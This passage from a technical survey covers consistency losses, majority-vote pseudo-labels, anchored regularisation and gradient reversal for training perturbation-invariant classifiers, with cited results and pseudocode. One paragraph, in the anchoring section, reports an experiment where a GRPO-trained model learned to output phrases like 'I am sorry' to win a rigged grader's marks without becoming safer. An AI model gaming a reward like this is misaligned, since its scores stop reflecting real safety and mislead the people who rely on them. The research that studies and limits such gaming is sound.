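| Fixed mean of raw scores | +0.19, +0.09, −0.41 | +0.33, +0.14, −0.56 |
| Fixed mean, sharpened with T = 0.5 | +0.10, 0.00, −0.50 | +0.30, +0.11, −0.67 |
| Mean without stop-gradient | +0.15, −0.01, −0.56 | +0.33, +0.09, −0.93 |

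The first row is the only one where multiplying one set of gradients by a single factor gives the other. With the sharpened target, the lightly compressed view already matches the consensus if the consensus includes its own prediction, but is pulled down if that prediction is left out. Without the stop-gradient, the gradient for that view reverses direction.

Leaving a view out can change its gradient more when the target is a vote. Suppose three views predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 for "fake", and the target is whichever class has the higher mean probability. The mean of all three is 0.53, so every view gets the target "fake", and the first view's gradient is −0.1. The mean of the other two is 0.35, so leaving the first view out gives it the target "real" and a gradient of +0.9. This protects training from a single overconfident view if that view is wrong, but if it is the only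 correct one, the loss pushes it strongly toward the wrong class.

### When most views share an error

Suppose heavy processing makes two of the three views of a fake look real, and the predictions are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. With the mean target, the gradients are +0.65, −0.25 and −0.40, and the largest one lowers the only correct prediction. The label loss raises that prediction with a strength of only 0.1, so the consistency loss outweighs it at any weight above 0.15. If all three predictions were 0.2, the consistency loss would have no gradient.

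Adding views helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each view is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time however many views there are. Liu and colleagues prove that averaging L views divides the variance of the prediction by L, but they assume that the predictions are independent. This assumption is unlikely to hold, because their views are mirrored and slightly noisy copies of one image.

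Without labels, training on a consensus can entrench a shared error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens when a language model trains on the majority vote among its own answers. If the majority is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer instead of the right one, so the wrong answer gets a larger share of the next vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one experiment in which a small model trained this way on competition mathematics, and the share of its answers that matched the most common one approached 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. In another experiment, sampling more answers made the votes less noisy, but it cannot correct a majority that is wrong on average.

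Those votes were among repeated answers to the same prompt. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) is closer to the case of views because its votes are among different renderings of the same input. Earlier researchers had reported gains on nine benchmarks from training on this kind of consensus. In the paper's five runs of the recipe, accuracy on held-out problem types fell every time, by 8.4 to 18.8 points when the model answered from a single rendering. Where the initial majority was wrong, training reinforced the wrong answer.

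With labels, training can reward agreement without rewarding shared mistakes. In *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images, and give a bonus only when the answers to both views agree and are correct. If the answers to the two views are correct with probabilities p₀ and p₁, the expected reward is ½(p₀ + p₁) + λp₀p₁, where λ is the size of the bonus. Raising either probability always increases this reward, so the bonus never gives the model an incentive to lower its accuracy on one view to match the other. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, average scores on mathematics and logic benchmarks rose modestly, from 50.6 to 52.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.1 to 43.5 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

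### Flip-Flop Consistency

Training on an unlabelled consensus doesn't always fail. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, applied it to eleven language datasets, with 4 to 15 differently worded prompts for each question. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers every version of the question, and each answer counts as a vote. If no answer gets more than half of the votes, the method skips the question.
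2. A cross-entropy loss trains every version towards the majority answer.
3. The method averages the predictions of the most confident versions that voted with the majority, and a KL loss pulls the remaining versions towards that average.

The third step, like leave-one-view consistency, matches versions of a question to a target they didn't help form, whereas in the second step each version's own vote counts toward the target. The comparison also includes swarm distillation, an earlier method in which two randomly chosen versions each learn from the other's prediction. The table shows average changes for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. Agreement is the chance that two random versions get the same answer, and F1 measures correctness by combining precision and recall.

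| Method | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 |
| Majority vote only (steps 1 and 2) | +11.68 | +8.36 |
| Full method | +11.62 | +8.94 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the majority vote. Adding the third step raised F1 by about half a point and left agreement essentially unchanged.

The swarm distillation result probably comes closest to a published test of leave-one-view consistency. Hejabi and colleagues prove that matching a prediction to several fixed targets with KL losses has the same gradient as matching it to their mean. Over many random pairs, the average gradient for each version of a question is therefore the same as if it were matched to the mean of all the others. In these experiments, the method did little to improve F1 and reduced agreement on seven of the eleven datasets. But Zhou and colleagues, who introduced swarm distillation in 2022,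 used a different model and reported a 14.6% relative gain in agreement, so the effect seems to depend on the setup. Neither experiment used labels in the loss, as training a perturbation-invariant classifier normally would.

Poor majority answers explain some of the failures. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, 99.6% of questions had a majority answer, but those answers scored an F1 of 1.2. F1 is also close to zero for a model that almost always answers "no", so the majority answers probably weren't wrong 99% of the time. Either way, high agreement didn't show that the model could do the task, and training raised agreement from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

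The results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, are harder to explain. The majority answers scored only 37.8, yet training raised the model's F1 from 35.4 to 70.3. One possible reason is that wrong votes were spread over three wrong endings, and only 68% of questions had a majority. Scattered errors may partly cancel out over a dataset, unlike a consistent bias towards one answer. Hejabi and colleagues also used labelled validation questions to choose which version of each trained model to keep, which may have screened out some of the collapses that would occur in a fully unlabelled procedure.

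### A trusted view as the anchor

If one view is known to be more reliable, it can serve as the target for all the others. DCPT uses the clean image this way. If the clean view predicts 0.9 and the other two predict 0.3 and 0.2, an anchored loss applies no pull to the clean prediction and pulls the others up with strengths of 0.6 and 0.7.

The accuracy of DCPT's baseline detector suggests that an anchor is the better choice there. The detector was right on 86.2% of clean images. A majority vote among its predictions on the clean view and at JPEG qualities 70 and 30 would be right only about 73% of the time, even if the errors on the three views were independent. A mean of probabilities could do better than a vote if the detector were less confident on the compressed views, but it would have to do much better to match the clean view alone.

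Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested anchoring in reinforcement learning. Their views are prompts that pose the same problem in different forms. Some are multiple-choice or true-or-false questions that a program can mark reliably. Others are open-ended questions graded by another language model, so an answer can score well without being good. The standard penalty, V-REx, adds the variance of the average losses across the forms. With two forms, this is proportional to (R_a − R_o)², where R_a is the average loss on the reliable form and R_o is the average loss on the open one. The penalty falls if the model improves on the open form, but also if it gets worse on the reliable one.

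Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) applies a stop-gradient, written sg, to the reliable form:

Ω = (R_o − sg[R_a])²

Training can no longer reduce the penalty by directly making the reliable form worse. Wang and colleagues note that performance on the reliable form can still change, because all the forms share the same weights.

They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics with GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the share of problems that the model handled correctly in every form. The test prompts were built differently from the training prompts.

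| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

AIR's gains are large, but it isn't clear how much consistency contributes to them. AIR's gradient is an ordinary reward gradient on the open prompts, scaled by how far they lag behind the anchor, so some of the improvement over plain GRPO may come from training harder on the prompts that were going badly. V-REx also trains harder on those prompts, so its poor results are better evidence that the stop-gradient matters. With GSPO, a related training method, AIR again helped on safety and moral reasoning, but the mathematics score fell from 54.9% to 51.3%.

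Wang and colleagues also prove that V-REx can reward damage to the anchor, but only when its weight exceeds 1/(R_o − R_a). Their rewards for open safety prompts range from −2 to 3.75. If the anchors' rewards are on a similar scale, the threshold is at least 0.17, while AIR's weight was 0.0008. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but if V-REx's weight was similarly small, the proof probably doesn't explain V-REx's losses.

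In another experiment, they replaced the grader for open prompts with a program that gave full marks for phrases such as "I am sorry". The model trained with plain GRPO learned to produce those phrases without becoming safer. The model trained with AIR also earned the marks, but it did well under a stricter judge. When open prompts score higher than the anchor, AIR pushes their scores back down, which limits this kind of reward hacking. It would also push down the score of an open answer that really was better, just as DCPT pulls a correct prediction towards a wrong one when the prediction from the clean view is wrong.

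### The cost of extra views

Leave-one-view consistency needs m forward and m backward passes per image in each training step. The targets take almost no extra computation because they reuse predictions the network has already made. With three views, a batch of 64 images requires 192 forward passes, compared with 128 for DCPT. At test time, the classifier still needs only one forward pass per image.

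Memory can be a tighter limit, because the network has to store intermediate results for every view until the backward pass. Since the stop-gradient treats the targets as constants, the training program can first compute all m predictions, storing nothing else, and then process the views again one at a time against those targets. This takes 2m forward passes but needs only enough memory for one view.

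Swarm distillation uses random pairs of views, which takes even less compute, at two forward passes per step for any m. The gradient is correct on average but noisier. This holds only when the target is a plain mean, because a vote or a sharpened target depends on all the views at once.

Language models require still more computation when the method scores every possible answer under every prompt. Some of the datasets that Hejabi and colleagues used have three answers and 15 prompts, which means 45 scores per question. Their training runs took about 3 to 23 hours per dataset. Zou and colleagues avoided extra sampling by splitting a fixed number of sampled answers between the two views, which leaves half as many for each.

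## Gradient reversal against classifiers of perturbation type and strength

Consistency losses compare views of the same image, while gradient reversal needs only a record of which perturbation each image went through. A second classifier learns to identify the perturbation from the features, and the feature extractor learns to raise that classifier's error. This aims only to match the feature distributions of clean and perturbed images.

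### Origin and the three networks

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced gradient reversal for cases where the training data come from two sources, or domains, and only one has labels. In one experiment, the labelled images were plain handwritten digits and the unlabelled ones were digits blended into patches of colour photographs. A network trained only on plain digits classified 57.5% of the blended digits correctly. Gradient reversal raised this to 81.5%, and training on labelled blended digits gave 98.9%. The method failed to adapt a network from plain digits to photographs of house numbers.

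Each perturbation type serves as a domain here, which is why the second classifier is called a "domain classifier". The digit results are a poor guide to the gains to expect, because ordinary augmentation already trains on labelled perturbed images and gradient reversal has to improve on that.

The system has a feature extractor f, a task head g and a domain classifier h, with weights θ_f, θ_g and θ_h. If L_y is the task loss and L_d is the domain classifier's cross-entropy, the objective is

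E = L_y(θ_f, θ_g) − λ · L_d(θ_f, θ_h)

The extractor and the task head minimise E. The domain classifier maximises it, which means minimising L_d because of the minus sign. The solution is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing only its own weights. With a learning rate μ, the three updates are:

- Feature extractor: θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)
- Task head: θ_g ← θ_g − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_g
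- Domain classifier: θ_h ← θ_h − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_h

Only the −λ in the first line differs from ordinary training. Ganin and Lempitsky put it in a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. The layer has no weights. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so standard software can carry out all three updates by minimising L_y + L_d. The extractor has to be trainable, so the method doesn't work with DCPT's frozen extractor.

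*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) extended the experiments and the theory, but its combined objective includes both the reversal layer and a minus sign before the domain loss. Implemented as written, this would train the domain classifier to fail and the extractor to make the perturbation easier to classify. The 2014 version has a plus sign, which matches the gradient updates.

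### One step in numbers

Suppose the extractor produces a single feature, with a value of 1 for a compressed image. The domain label is 1 for compressed images and 0 for clean ones, and the domain classifier multiplies the feature by a weight of 2.

1. The domain classifier's score is 2 × 1 = 2. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.881 that the image is compressed, so the loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127.
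2. The gradient with respect to the score is the probability minus the label, 0.881 − 1 = −0.119.
3. The gradient with respect to the feature is 2 × (−0.119) = −0.238. Training moves against the gradient, so without reversal the extractor would increase the feature and make compression easier to detect.
4. With λ at 0.5, the reversal layer turns −0.238 into +0.119, and the extractor lowers the feature instead.
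5. The gradient for the domain classifier's own weight is 1 × (−0.119) = −0.119. It doesn't pass through the layer, so the weight grows and the classifier improves.

If training could adjust the feature directly, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the feature to 0.988 and raise the weight to 2.012. The score would drop to 1.988. A clean image's feature of −1 would rise by the same amount, so the features of the two kinds of image would move closer together.

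The task loss also affects the feature. If its gradient with respect to the feature is −0.3, the total gradient is −0.181 and the feature grows despite the reversal. The size of λ therefore determines how useful a feature must be to the task for training to keep it.

### The gradual start

Ganin and Lempitsky increased λ during training according to

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. The domain classifier begins with random weights, so its early gradients say little about how the perturbation affects the features, and reversing them would mostly add noise. Ganin and Lempitsky didn't tune the schedule, so the 10 in the formula has no special status.

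Ganin and colleagues specify that the schedule applies only to the extractor, while the domain classifier always trains at full weight. It is easy to multiply the whole domain loss by λ by mistake. The domain classifier then also gets almost no gradient at first, and it may still be close to random when the reversal takes effect.

### What the domain classifier's loss measures

Let D be the perturbation label and Z the features. For images with the feature vector z, the true probability of each perturbation is p(d|z), and the domain classifier predicts q(d|z). Its expected loss on those images is

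−Σ p(d|z) ln q(d|z) = H(D|Z = z) + KL(p‖q)

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty. The best possible domain classifier brings the KL term to zero, so its average loss is H(D|Z), the uncertainty about the perturbation that remains once the features are known. By the definition of mutual information,

best loss = H(D|Z) = H(D) − I(D;Z)

The mix of perturbations in the training data fixes the entropy H(D), so any increase in the best classifier's loss lowers the mutual information between perturbation and features by the same amount.

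With four equally common types, H(D) is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, which is the loss of a classifier that assigns 25% probability to each type regardless of the features. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) uses such a mix of clean recordings and copies with added noise, music or speech, and trains an augmentation classifier behind a reversal layer. If the best loss on four such types were 0.9 nats, the features would contain 0.486 nats of information about the type. The chance-level loss also depends on how common each type is. If half of the images are clean and each of the other three types makes up a sixth, it falls to 1.242 nats.

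A real domain classifier is never quite optimal, so H(D) minus its loss is only a lower bound on the information the features contain about the perturbation. A loss of 1.386 could mean that the features contain no such information, or that they contain some that this classifier can't extract. Above 1.386, the classifier is making confident mistakes and would have a lower loss if it ignored the features.

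### Heads for type and strength

An ordinary classification head with one class per type can predict the perturbation type. Strength can be predicted by regression or classified into bins. Classification ignores the order of the bins, so it penalizes mistaking the weakest blur for the strongest no more than mistaking it for the next one up. Regression with a squared error uses the order, but it detects a feature only if the average strength changes with that feature. Suppose blur widths of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and a feature is 1 when the width is 2 and 0 otherwise. The best regression prediction is 2 for both values of the feature, the same as it would be without the feature, even though the feature contains 0.64 nats of information about the width that a head with three bins would detect.

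A single strength head for all types would work badly. With the settings in DCPT, JPEG quality has a variance of 500, compared with 0.67 for blur width and 0.04 for the downsizing factor, so nearly all of the squared error could come from JPEG. Rescaling each strength to run from 0 to 1 corrects this imbalance, but the strongest blur and the strongest compression still do different damage and leave different traces. The head would have to identify the type before it could estimate the strength. With one strength head per type, each head receives only images with its own perturbation.

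These heads can't replace the type head. If all blurred images had features in one region and all compressed images in another, every strength head could be at chance while the type was obvious. The chain rule for mutual information divides the work between the heads:

I(K, S; Z) = I(K; Z) + I(S; Z | K)

where K is the type and S the strength. The type head addresses the first term and the strength heads the second, which is an average over the types weighted by how common they are. To match that weighting, the training program should add up the strength losses and divide by the size of the whole batch. Dividing each head's loss by its own number of images would give a rare type as much influence as a common one.

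Clean images need their own class in the type head. Without one, the domain classifier isn't trained to separate them from perturbed images, so the reversed gradient doesn't bring the two together. It is simplest to leave clean images out of the strength heads. Giving them a strength of zero also makes sense for blur, since a width of zero changes nothing, but JPEG compression alters an image slightly even at quality 100. "Clean" means only that the training program added no perturbation, so clean images can include photographs that were already JPEGs, like some of those in TextRich.

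*Augmentation adversarial training for self-supervised speaker recognition* (2020) avoids separate heads. Its domain classifier receives the features of two different speech segments and predicts whether they went through the same augmentation. This design needs no scales or bins for type and strength, and the chance-level loss is ln 2 however many perturbations there are. But a yes-or-no label for a pair is a less detailed training signal than the exact setting.

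### Continuous nuisance variables

*Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) trains a second network, the adversary, to predict a probability distribution for a continuous nuisance (unwanted) variable. The distribution is a mixture of bell curves, and the adversary's loss is the negative logarithm of the density at the true value, so the method needs neither bins nor a squared error. A mixture can represent a prediction that the perturbation is either weak or strong, but not medium, which a single predicted number can't.

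The information formula still holds, but H(D) becomes a differential entropy, whose value depends on the units. If JPEG quality is uniform between 30 and 90, the chance-level loss is ln 60, or 4.09 nats. If quality is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the chance-level loss is 0 and any better loss is negative. Only the gap between the chance-level loss and the observed loss can be interpreted without knowing the units.

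In Louppe and colleagues' toy problem, the network has to separate two clouds of points, and the position of one cloud depends on a normally distributed variable. After adversarial training, the classifier's scores had almost the same distribution whatever the value of that variable, and the adversary's loss approached the chance level of 1.419. The classifier also lost some accuracy. They prove that if the objective reaches its theoretical minimum, the classifier is both optimal and independent of the variable, but in this problem no classifier can be both.

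How much accuracy to give up depends on what the classifier is for. In a particle-physics example, the classifier had to distinguish the debris of a particular particle from that of ordinary collisions, and the unwanted variable was whether other collisions overlapped with the event. The statistical significance of a discovery, on a measure that allows for this uncertainty, peaked at about 7 without the adversary and 7.8 with λ at 10, but fell again with λ at 500. In these experiments, the adversary received only the classifier's final score, so the method matched the distributions of outputs, but the features could still differ.

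### Other ways to confuse the domain classifier

Gradient reversal rewards the extractor for making a fixed domain classifier confidently wrong. In *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, Tzeng and colleagues (2015) instead train the extractor to make the classifier uncertain. The classifier still trains on the true labels, but the extractor minimises the cross-entropy between the classifier's predictions and a uniform distribution. With two perturbation types, this loss is lowest when the classifier gives each a probability of 50%. The classifier and extractor must be updated separately.

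A third option, which Ganin and Lempitsky describe in an appendix, trains the extractor on swapped domain labels. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the domain classifier's score for the correct type, depending on the probability the classifier gives that type. A negative number means the loss pushes the score up.

| Probability of the correct type | Reversal, λ = 1 | Swapped labels | Uniform target |
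|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The reversed gradient is weakest when the perturbation is easiest to identify and strongest when the classifier is already wrong. The uniform target corrects predicted probabilities that are too high or too low, but it assumes that all types are equally common. If half of the images are clean, a classifier that gets no information from the features predicts 50% for clean, while a uniform target over four types sets it at 25%. Balancing the batches or using the actual frequencies as the target solves this.

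*Improving Distortion Robustness of Self-supervised Speech Processing Tasks with Domain Adaptation* (2022) compares several such choices on speech. Only the clean training recordings had task labels. Recordings distorted by background noise, artificial noise or reverberation entered training through the domain loss. One domain classifier predicted the type of distortion, with clean speech as an additional class, and another distinguished only clean from distorted speech. A third version used the entropy of the domain classifier's predictions as its loss. The table gives accuracy on the distortions used in training, with λ = 0.001. The last column is for a network trained with task labels for both clean and distorted speech.

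| Task | Clean speech only | Named distortion | Clean or distorted | Entropy | All speech labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a command | 96.9% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Emotion | 57.3% | 65.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 69.3% |
| Keyword | 93.4% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 94.9% | 96.5% |
| Speaker identity | 65.5% | 72.3% | 78.7% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

Labelling the type of distortion has no consistent advantage over labelling speech as clean or distorted. The entropy result is hard to interpret because the formula contains no distortion labels. If the domain classifier was trained on entropy alone, as the paper's update rule implies, it had no training signal for telling distortions apart. The last column is the most relevant to perturbation-invariant training, where perturbed copies need no extra labelling. Training on labelled distorted speech beat every version of domain confusion in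 the table, though it also used twice as many labelled recordings.

Speech transcription, the fifth task, was more sensitive to λ. When the domain classifier predicted the type of distortion, the word error rate on distorted speech fell from 10.2% to 9.7% at λ = 0.001 but rose to 11.7% at λ = 0.01.

It is also possible to do without a domain classifier. *Deep Domain Confusion* (2014), an earlier paper by Tzeng and colleagues, penalises the distance between the average features of the two domains. As *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021) writes it, the total loss is

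L = L_y + λ · ‖mean f(x_S) − mean f(x_T)‖²

where x_S and x_T are images from the two domains. The penalty applies at a narrow extra layer, and the same distance guides the choice of where to put the layer and how wide to make it. With no second network to train, there is no contest that could become unstable. But equal averages are a weak condition. If a feature is 0 for every clean image and +1 or −1, equally often, for compressed ones, both averages are 0 and the penalty is satisfied, although the feature identifies compression perfectly.

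Ganin and Lempitsky call matching averages a "first-order" approximation to their approach, gradient reversal. They compared the two methods on photographs of office objects, using the same network architecture for both. In the hardest of the three cases, going from shop photographs to webcam images, accuracy was 67.3% with reversal and 59.4% with matched averages. The gaps in the other two cases were about two points. Reversal also had more unlabelled images to train on, so the domain classifier may not account for the whole difference.

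### Weak gradients, oscillation and weak domain classifiers

The top row of the variants table is a problem early in training, when perturbed features may be very easy to recognise. In the worked step, a feature of 3 instead of 1 would give a score of 6 and a probability of 0.998. The gradient on the feature would be −0.005 before reversal, about a fiftieth of its earlier size, even though the compression is easier to detect in this image. Swapped labels or a uniform target would restore a strong gradient. Ganin and Lempitsky tried swapped labels and saw no significant improvement, so weak gradients may not have limited their experiments.

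The bottom row causes the opposite problem, because a single unusual example that the domain classifier gets badly wrong can produce a very large reversed gradient. Jung and Kim (2020), in *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, cite an earlier speech-synthesis system in which such outliers made training unstable. Like that system's developers, they limit the size of the gradients, in their case to 0.1.

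Oscillation can occur even without outliers. Suppose the feature is a for compressed images and −a for clean ones, and the domain classifier multiplies it by a weight w. If s is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer, one simultaneous step with λ = 1 changes the two numbers as follows:

w ← w + μsa

a ← a − μsw

Squaring and adding shows that a² + w² grows by a factor of 1 + μ²s² at every step, so the pair can never settle at a = w = 0, the point where the features match. The features move toward each other, but by the time they meet, the domain classifier's weight is large and the reversed gradient drives them past each other. The classifier then learns the opposite rule, and the cycle repeats with a slightly larger swing.

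This calculation updates the feature directly and leaves out the task loss, so real systems may behave better. Enough weight decay on the domain classifier also damps the swings by steadily shrinking w. Still, the calculation contradicts Ganin and Lempitsky's statement that their updates converge to a saddle point, if that is meant as a general rule. Louppe and colleagues update the adversary several times for each classifier update, to keep the adversary close to its optimum, and say that convergence with a finite number of steps remains to be proven. A domain loss that hovers near chance could come from matched features or from features that keep changing sides, so it helps to freeze the extractor now and then and train the domain classifier until it has adapted to the current features.

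A weak domain classifier can fail to provide a useful gradient. In the example where compressed images have features of +1 or −1 and clean ones have 0, the best linear domain classifier has a weight of zero and a chance-level loss of ln 2. The extractor therefore gets no gradient, even though a classifier with one hidden layer could identify every compressed image. Ganin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires the domain classifier to be able to represent every function that the task head can. Their earlier paper is stricter, requiring it to be able to represent any disagreement between two task heads. Neither condition ensures that training finds the right function, so the features may still contain domain information that the classifier fails to detect.

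### Nuisance-Label Supervision

Nuisance-Label Supervision (NLS; Wei and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct published test of gradient reversal with perturbation settings as labels. The labels come from three sources that require no annotation: the settings of image augmentations, such as the standard deviation of added noise; records kept during filming, such as the camera's position; and the settings of a program that renders synthetic videos. Each labeled factor has its own three-layer classifier behind a gradient reversal layer.

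They introduced gradient reversal more abruptly than Ganin and Lempitsky did. λ was 0 for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and 0.05 afterwards, small enough that the nuisance loss wouldn't interfere with the main task. In the paper's formula, λ multiplies the whole nuisance loss. If the code did the same, the nuisance classifiers learned nothing during those ten epochs, so the delay gave them no head start.

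Wei and colleagues tested NLS on three datasets. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with fifteen kinds of corruption. UCF101 has videos of 101 human actions, to which they applied nine corruptions. NTU RGB-D has videos of 60 actions filmed under controlled conditions. The NTU RGB-D test videos in the table had camera positions, actors and surroundings that were absent from training.

| Test | Baseline | With added training data | With added data and NLS |
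|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C | 86.86% | 92.39% (noisy digits) | 92.51% |
| UCF101, corrupted | 77.85% | 90.18% (corrupted videos) | 90.73% |
| NTU RGB-D, new conditions | 64.50% | 68.75% (synthetic videos) | 70.40% |

The extra data account for most of the improvement in every case. NLS adds 0.12 points on MNIST-C, 0.55 on UCF101 and 1.65 on NTU RGB-D. Wei and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, and the 0.12-point gain could easily be chance. The UCF101 gain is more believable because it is averaged over three splits of the data and appears for all nine corruptions. On clean videos, augmentation lowered accuracy from 93.41% to 92.30%, and adding NLS raised it to 92.73%.

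On UCF101, each nuisance classifier received only videos with its own corruption, so it could learn to predict that corruption's settings but not to distinguish corrupted videos from clean ones. By the chain rule above, this targets information about strength within a type, but not information about the type. A type head with a clean class might have helped more, but nobody seems to have tested this on UCF101.

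The largest gain came from factors that aren't usually considered perturbations. The synthetic NTU RGB-D videos varied the camera over 240 positions and took the textures of people and backgrounds from 1,000 photographs. Compression can't change the camera angle of an existing video, so the 1.65-point gain may not carry over to JPEG or blur. NLS on the filming records, without synthetic videos, added 1.07 points. On the dataset's two standard splits, where training and test conditions are more alike, it added 0.5 and 0.4 points. When Wei and colleagues trained only on synthetic videos and tested on real ones, accuracy rose from 18.16% to 20.40%.

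They also propose a measure of how much a network's features reveal about a factor, the Dependency Degree. After training, they freeze the feature extractor, train a new classifier to predict the factor from the features, and compute

Dependency Degree = log(classifier's accuracy / accuracy of random guessing)

With four equally common perturbation types, an accuracy of 80% gives ln(0.80/0.25) = 1.16, perfect accuracy gives 1.39 and chance gives 0. The maximum depends on the number of classes and is 5.48 for 240 camera positions, so a value that indicates near-perfect recognition of perturbation type would indicate only weak recognition of camera position.

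Unequal class sizes distort the measure. If half of the images are clean and the rest have one of three perturbation types, a classifier that always answers "clean" is right 50% of the time, twice the rate of random guessing. The Dependency Degree is then 0.69 even though the features contain no information about the perturbation. A balanced test set avoids this problem. So does replacing accuracy with the gap between chance and the cross-entropy loss, which gives a lower-bound estimate of the mutual information.

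Adding NLS sharply lowered the Dependency Degree for camera position, background and actor. Wei and colleagues trained and tested these classifiers on synthetic videos, so the drop is weaker evidence about real footage. A new classifier may also miss information that a stronger one would detect.

### Speaker removal in spoofing detection

More recently, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) applied gradient reversal to the audio counterpart of detecting generated images. In *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, they train a network to distinguish genuine speech from speech that a computer has generated or converted. They use gradient reversal to remove the speaker's identity rather than a perturbation. The genuine recordings in their training data cover only a narrow range of voices, so a detector can score well by recognising who is speaking.

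Their system doesn't need speaker labels for the detection data. A separate network, trained on over a million recordings of 5,994 speakers, turns each recording into a vector that describes the voice. A regression head behind a gradient reversal layer replaces the domain classifier and predicts this vector from the detector's features. The same design could use a pretrained network that recognises compression or blur when nobody has recorded the settings.

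Removing everything related to the voice could also remove signs that the speech was generated. To limit this, a variational information bottleneck deliberately weakens the speaker head, which serves as the domain classifier. The bottleneck injects noise and penalises the head for using more information than it needs, so the gradient reversal should act mainly on the strongest speaker cues.

They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses generated speech as often as it rejects genuine speech. The table gives results pooled across nine test datasets.

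| Detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.67% |
| Reversal with speaker labels from the training data (earlier method) | 12.83% |
| Bottleneck only | 11.83% |
| Reversal only | 11.37% |
| Reversal and bottleneck | 10.15% |

Reversal helps both on its own and alongside a bottleneck, but the bottleneck without reversal gives most of the same gain. The four versions of the new system also don't cleanly isolate the two components. A detector without reversal has no speaker head, so its bottleneck presumably sits in the head that detects generated speech, where it has a different function.

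The results also differ widely between datasets, which the pooled figures don't show. On SONAR, the error fell from 24.37% to 9.37% with the bottleneck alone, but was 23.17% with both components. On DFADD, reversal alone lowered the error from 2.11% to 1.72%, while the full system raised it to 4.13%.

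## Training with both losses at once

One training step can include both leave-one-view consistency and gradient reversal. The combined objective below is assembled from published parts. The nearest published system seems to be CAFRL, a detector of manipulated face videos that Aliyev and Rustamov (2026) built and tested in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*. CAFRL pulls some features of a compressed view towards those of the clean view, and reverses the gradient of a classifier that predicts the compression level. Its consistency target is always the clean view, and it has no type loss because H.264 video compression is its only perturbation type.

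### The objective and one training step

For each image, the training program makes m views, one of them clean. There are four losses, each averaged over all the views in the batch:

- L_task is the cross-entropy between a view's prediction and the correct label.
- L_view is the cross-entropy between a view's prediction and the mean prediction for the image's other views, with a stop-gradient on that mean.
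- L_type is the cross-entropy of the type head, which has "clean" as one of its classes.
- L_strength is the cross-entropy of the strength head for the view's perturbation type, with strengths sorted into bins. Clean views contribute zero.

The feature extractor minimises

L_task + α · L_view − λ_K · L_type − λ_S · L_strength

The table shows how each loss changes each part of the network.

| Loss | Feature extractor | Task head | Type head | Strength heads |
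|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_task | lowers it | lowers it | no effect | no effect |
| L_view | lowers it | lowers it | no effect | no effect |
| L_type | raises it | no effect | lowers it | no effect |
| L_strength | raises it | no effect | no effect | lowers it |

In pseudocode, one step is:

```
for each image x with label y:
    view[1] = x, with type "clean"
    for i = 2 to m:
        draw type k[i] and strength s[i], ignoring x and y
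        view[i] = perturb(x, k[i], s[i])

    for i = 1 to m:
        z[i] = extractor(view[i])
        p[i] = softmax(task_head(z[i]))
        a[i] = type_head(reverse(z[i], lambda_K))
        if view[i] is perturbed:
            b[i] = strength_head[k[i]](reverse(z[i], lambda_S))

    for i = 1 to m:
        t[i] = stop_gradient(mean of p[j] for all j except i)

average the four losses over all views in the batch
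total = L_task + alpha * L_view + L_type + L_strength
take one gradient step on total for all weights
```

Here `reverse` is the gradient reversal layer, so all four losses have plus signs in the code. With three views per image and three equally common perturbation types, a third of the views are clean and each type makes up two ninths. The type head's chance-level loss is therefore 1.37 nats.

### Identical features and matched distributions

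If every view of an image has the same features, those features depend only on the image. The program samples the perturbation independently of the image, so the features contain no information about the perturbation, and no domain classifier can do better than chance. Perfect feature consistency would therefore make the reversed losses redundant.

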